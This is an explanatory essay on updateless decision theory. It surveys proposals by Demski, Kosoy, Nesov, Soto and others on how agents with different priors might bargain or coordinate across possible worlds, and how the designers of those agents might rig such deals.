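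A designer who controls the division could use it to rig the deals. If she lists the hypothesis for world B four times, the unweighted product counts it four times, and the amount given in B falls from 1 to about 0.87. Weighting prevents this because the four copies share one weight. She could also add a pair of hypotheses with exactly opposite values. Whatever one gains the other loses, so neither can gain, the product is always 0, and the agent has no reason to leave its fallback. Demski acknowledges this weakness and expects that methods based on machine learning will often produce an exact opposite for every hypothesis, which would leave no policy that all of them prefer. He tentatively proposes bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the right one.

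### Different rules for physics and logic

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, agrees with Demski that no agent can both stick entirely to its prior and learn. She proposes that an agent should keep its prior about physics but learn about logic. Her formal version is a no-regret condition, which roughly requires an agent to do about as well in the long run as if it had known the relevant facts from the start. She believes this condition implies something like Eventual Learning but hasn't proved it.

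An agent that follows Kosoy's proposal keeps paying Omega in the endless mugging if Omega tossed a coin, but eventually stops if Omega used a digit of pi. It keeps trading with agents who would have existed if physical events had gone differently, and stops trading with those whose existence would require different mathematics. A reader of Demski's essay had a similar preference, but for a different reason: changing the digit of pi would contradict other things the reader knew, while changing the result of the coin toss would not.

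The proposal would rule out deals like Dai's over staples and paperclips, which fail once the agent in control acts on the digit of pi. The line between physics and logic is also hard to draw. A computer's "coin toss" follows mathematically from a starting number. The agent's uncertainty about the result is physical if it doesn't know that number, but logical if it knows the number and hasn't done the calculation. Someone who wants the agent to keep paying could therefore use a real coin, and someone who wants it to stop could arrange the same gamble with a calculation. The proposal also does nothing about Lizard World, which contains no contradiction. A designer could still rig the agent's deals through the physical part of the prior.

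### Nearby partners first

Nesov thinks of updateless choice as coordination between possible versions of an agent. To coordinate with a version that saw something else, an agent has to reason from what the two have in common, so in effect it chooses how much to forget. An agent that saw a coin land tails only has to forget the result to coordinate with the version that saw heads. To coordinate with a version that grew up under other laws of physics, it would have to forget nearly everything, and what remained would hardly help it decide what to do.

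Nesov concludes that agents should begin with local commitments between closely related versions. Each commitment can then act as an agent of its own and, as it becomes more capable, coordinate with commitments that its makers couldn't reach. He thinks a commitment is bad if it refuses to take part in later rounds.

This approach doesn't require anyone to weight every possible world in advance. The first partners should also be the easiest to trade with, because they share nearly all their information and so will probably give similar odds. By the condition for agents with different priors, they can then trade even if a gift is worth only slightly more to the recipient than to the giver. The agent may never reach partners as remote as the lizards. However, the approach is vague, since Nesov gives no measure of closeness and no rule for dividing the gains. Early commitments could also use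 up resources that later partners would have given more for. A designer could exploit the order of commitments by having her agent first commit to versions that share her aims, so that they enter the wider negotiations as a bloc.

A participant in another LessWrong discussion, who credits a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, proposes something similar for agents that aren't versions of each other. The agents would first look for a small set of partners that is a Schelling point, a choice that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches, and the first deal might include whoever wins the race to build advanced AI, whether humans or AIs, in all the branches that split off after the day ChatGPT came out. These winners could then deal as a group with branches that split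 off earlier. Later rounds would bring in worlds outside the quantum multiverse, and finally worlds with different logic.

If the many-worlds interpretation is right, the first partners exist but are distant. If there is only one branch, they are merely possible, but an updateless agent could still use the same list. An agreed distribution also gives everyone the same weights. This would help the two agents who couldn't trade because each favoured its own world by 9 to 1, even though every gift tripled in value.

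The participant expects trade to become harder as the range of possible agents widens, because fewer agents will agree on the distribution or be able to guess what the others want. They may not even share a preference for short descriptions, since the inhabitants of a world with different logic might favour long ones. The participant also does not know how to please someone who has power in a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

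Manipulators would probably try to influence the starting date, because a later date keeps out more rivals. But a date that suits only one party won't stand out to the rest, and an agent that insists on it will find few partners. The danger is greater when several dates seem equally natural, such as the release of ChatGPT and the building of the first electronic computer, because each party can then sincerely defend the date that favours it.

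### Is any update safe in general?

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that no general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones. An agent that lets new information change its actions responds better in some worlds and is easier to exploit in others. In the game of Chicken, reconsidering saves Alice from crashing into a crazy predictor but loses her a point against a normal one. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if crazy predictors deserve a prior weight above 1/10. If her principles wrongly give them 0.05, she will keep daring however often she crashes.

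Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it reacts as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but his concern was how far an agent's actions should depend on what it learns. Agents with different priors will answer this differently, so they may fail to coordinate. He had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would end up with compatible priors. Without such an argument, agreed distributions may not extend past the first few circles.

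Demski suggested that an agent could safely update on which beliefs it endorses. Soto objected that some possible world might punish that update. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen, provided the resulting theory still behaves sensibly when it does. He added that an agent facing the same offer many times can accept some of the offers and refuse the rest. Soto answered that it still has to choose each time. In the example with five offers, the compromise gains $20,000 of a possible $50,000 on heads and loses $200 of a possible $500 on tails, so it divides the loss between heads and tails without removing the conflict. Soto concludes that researchers should study the priors people actually have and the environments they actually face. Demski thinks general theories can be useful even with unrealistic assumptions, and points out that Newton's theory of gravity still gives nearly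 the right answers in most cases.

Wyeth, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), also thinks that consistency can conflict with learning at the extremes, and he counts updateless decision theory as one. Demski, in a 2026 essay, is more favourable to the theory but acknowledges a related drawback. If an agent's prior matches the real probabilities in a decision problem, the updateless policy does best on average. But no single updateless procedure does best in every problem, because the problem doesn't supply the prior. Causal and evidential agents don't need one, since they work from their current beliefs. Demski suggests that an agent could carry a prior alongside its current beliefs and let both change over time, a form of open-minded updatelessness.
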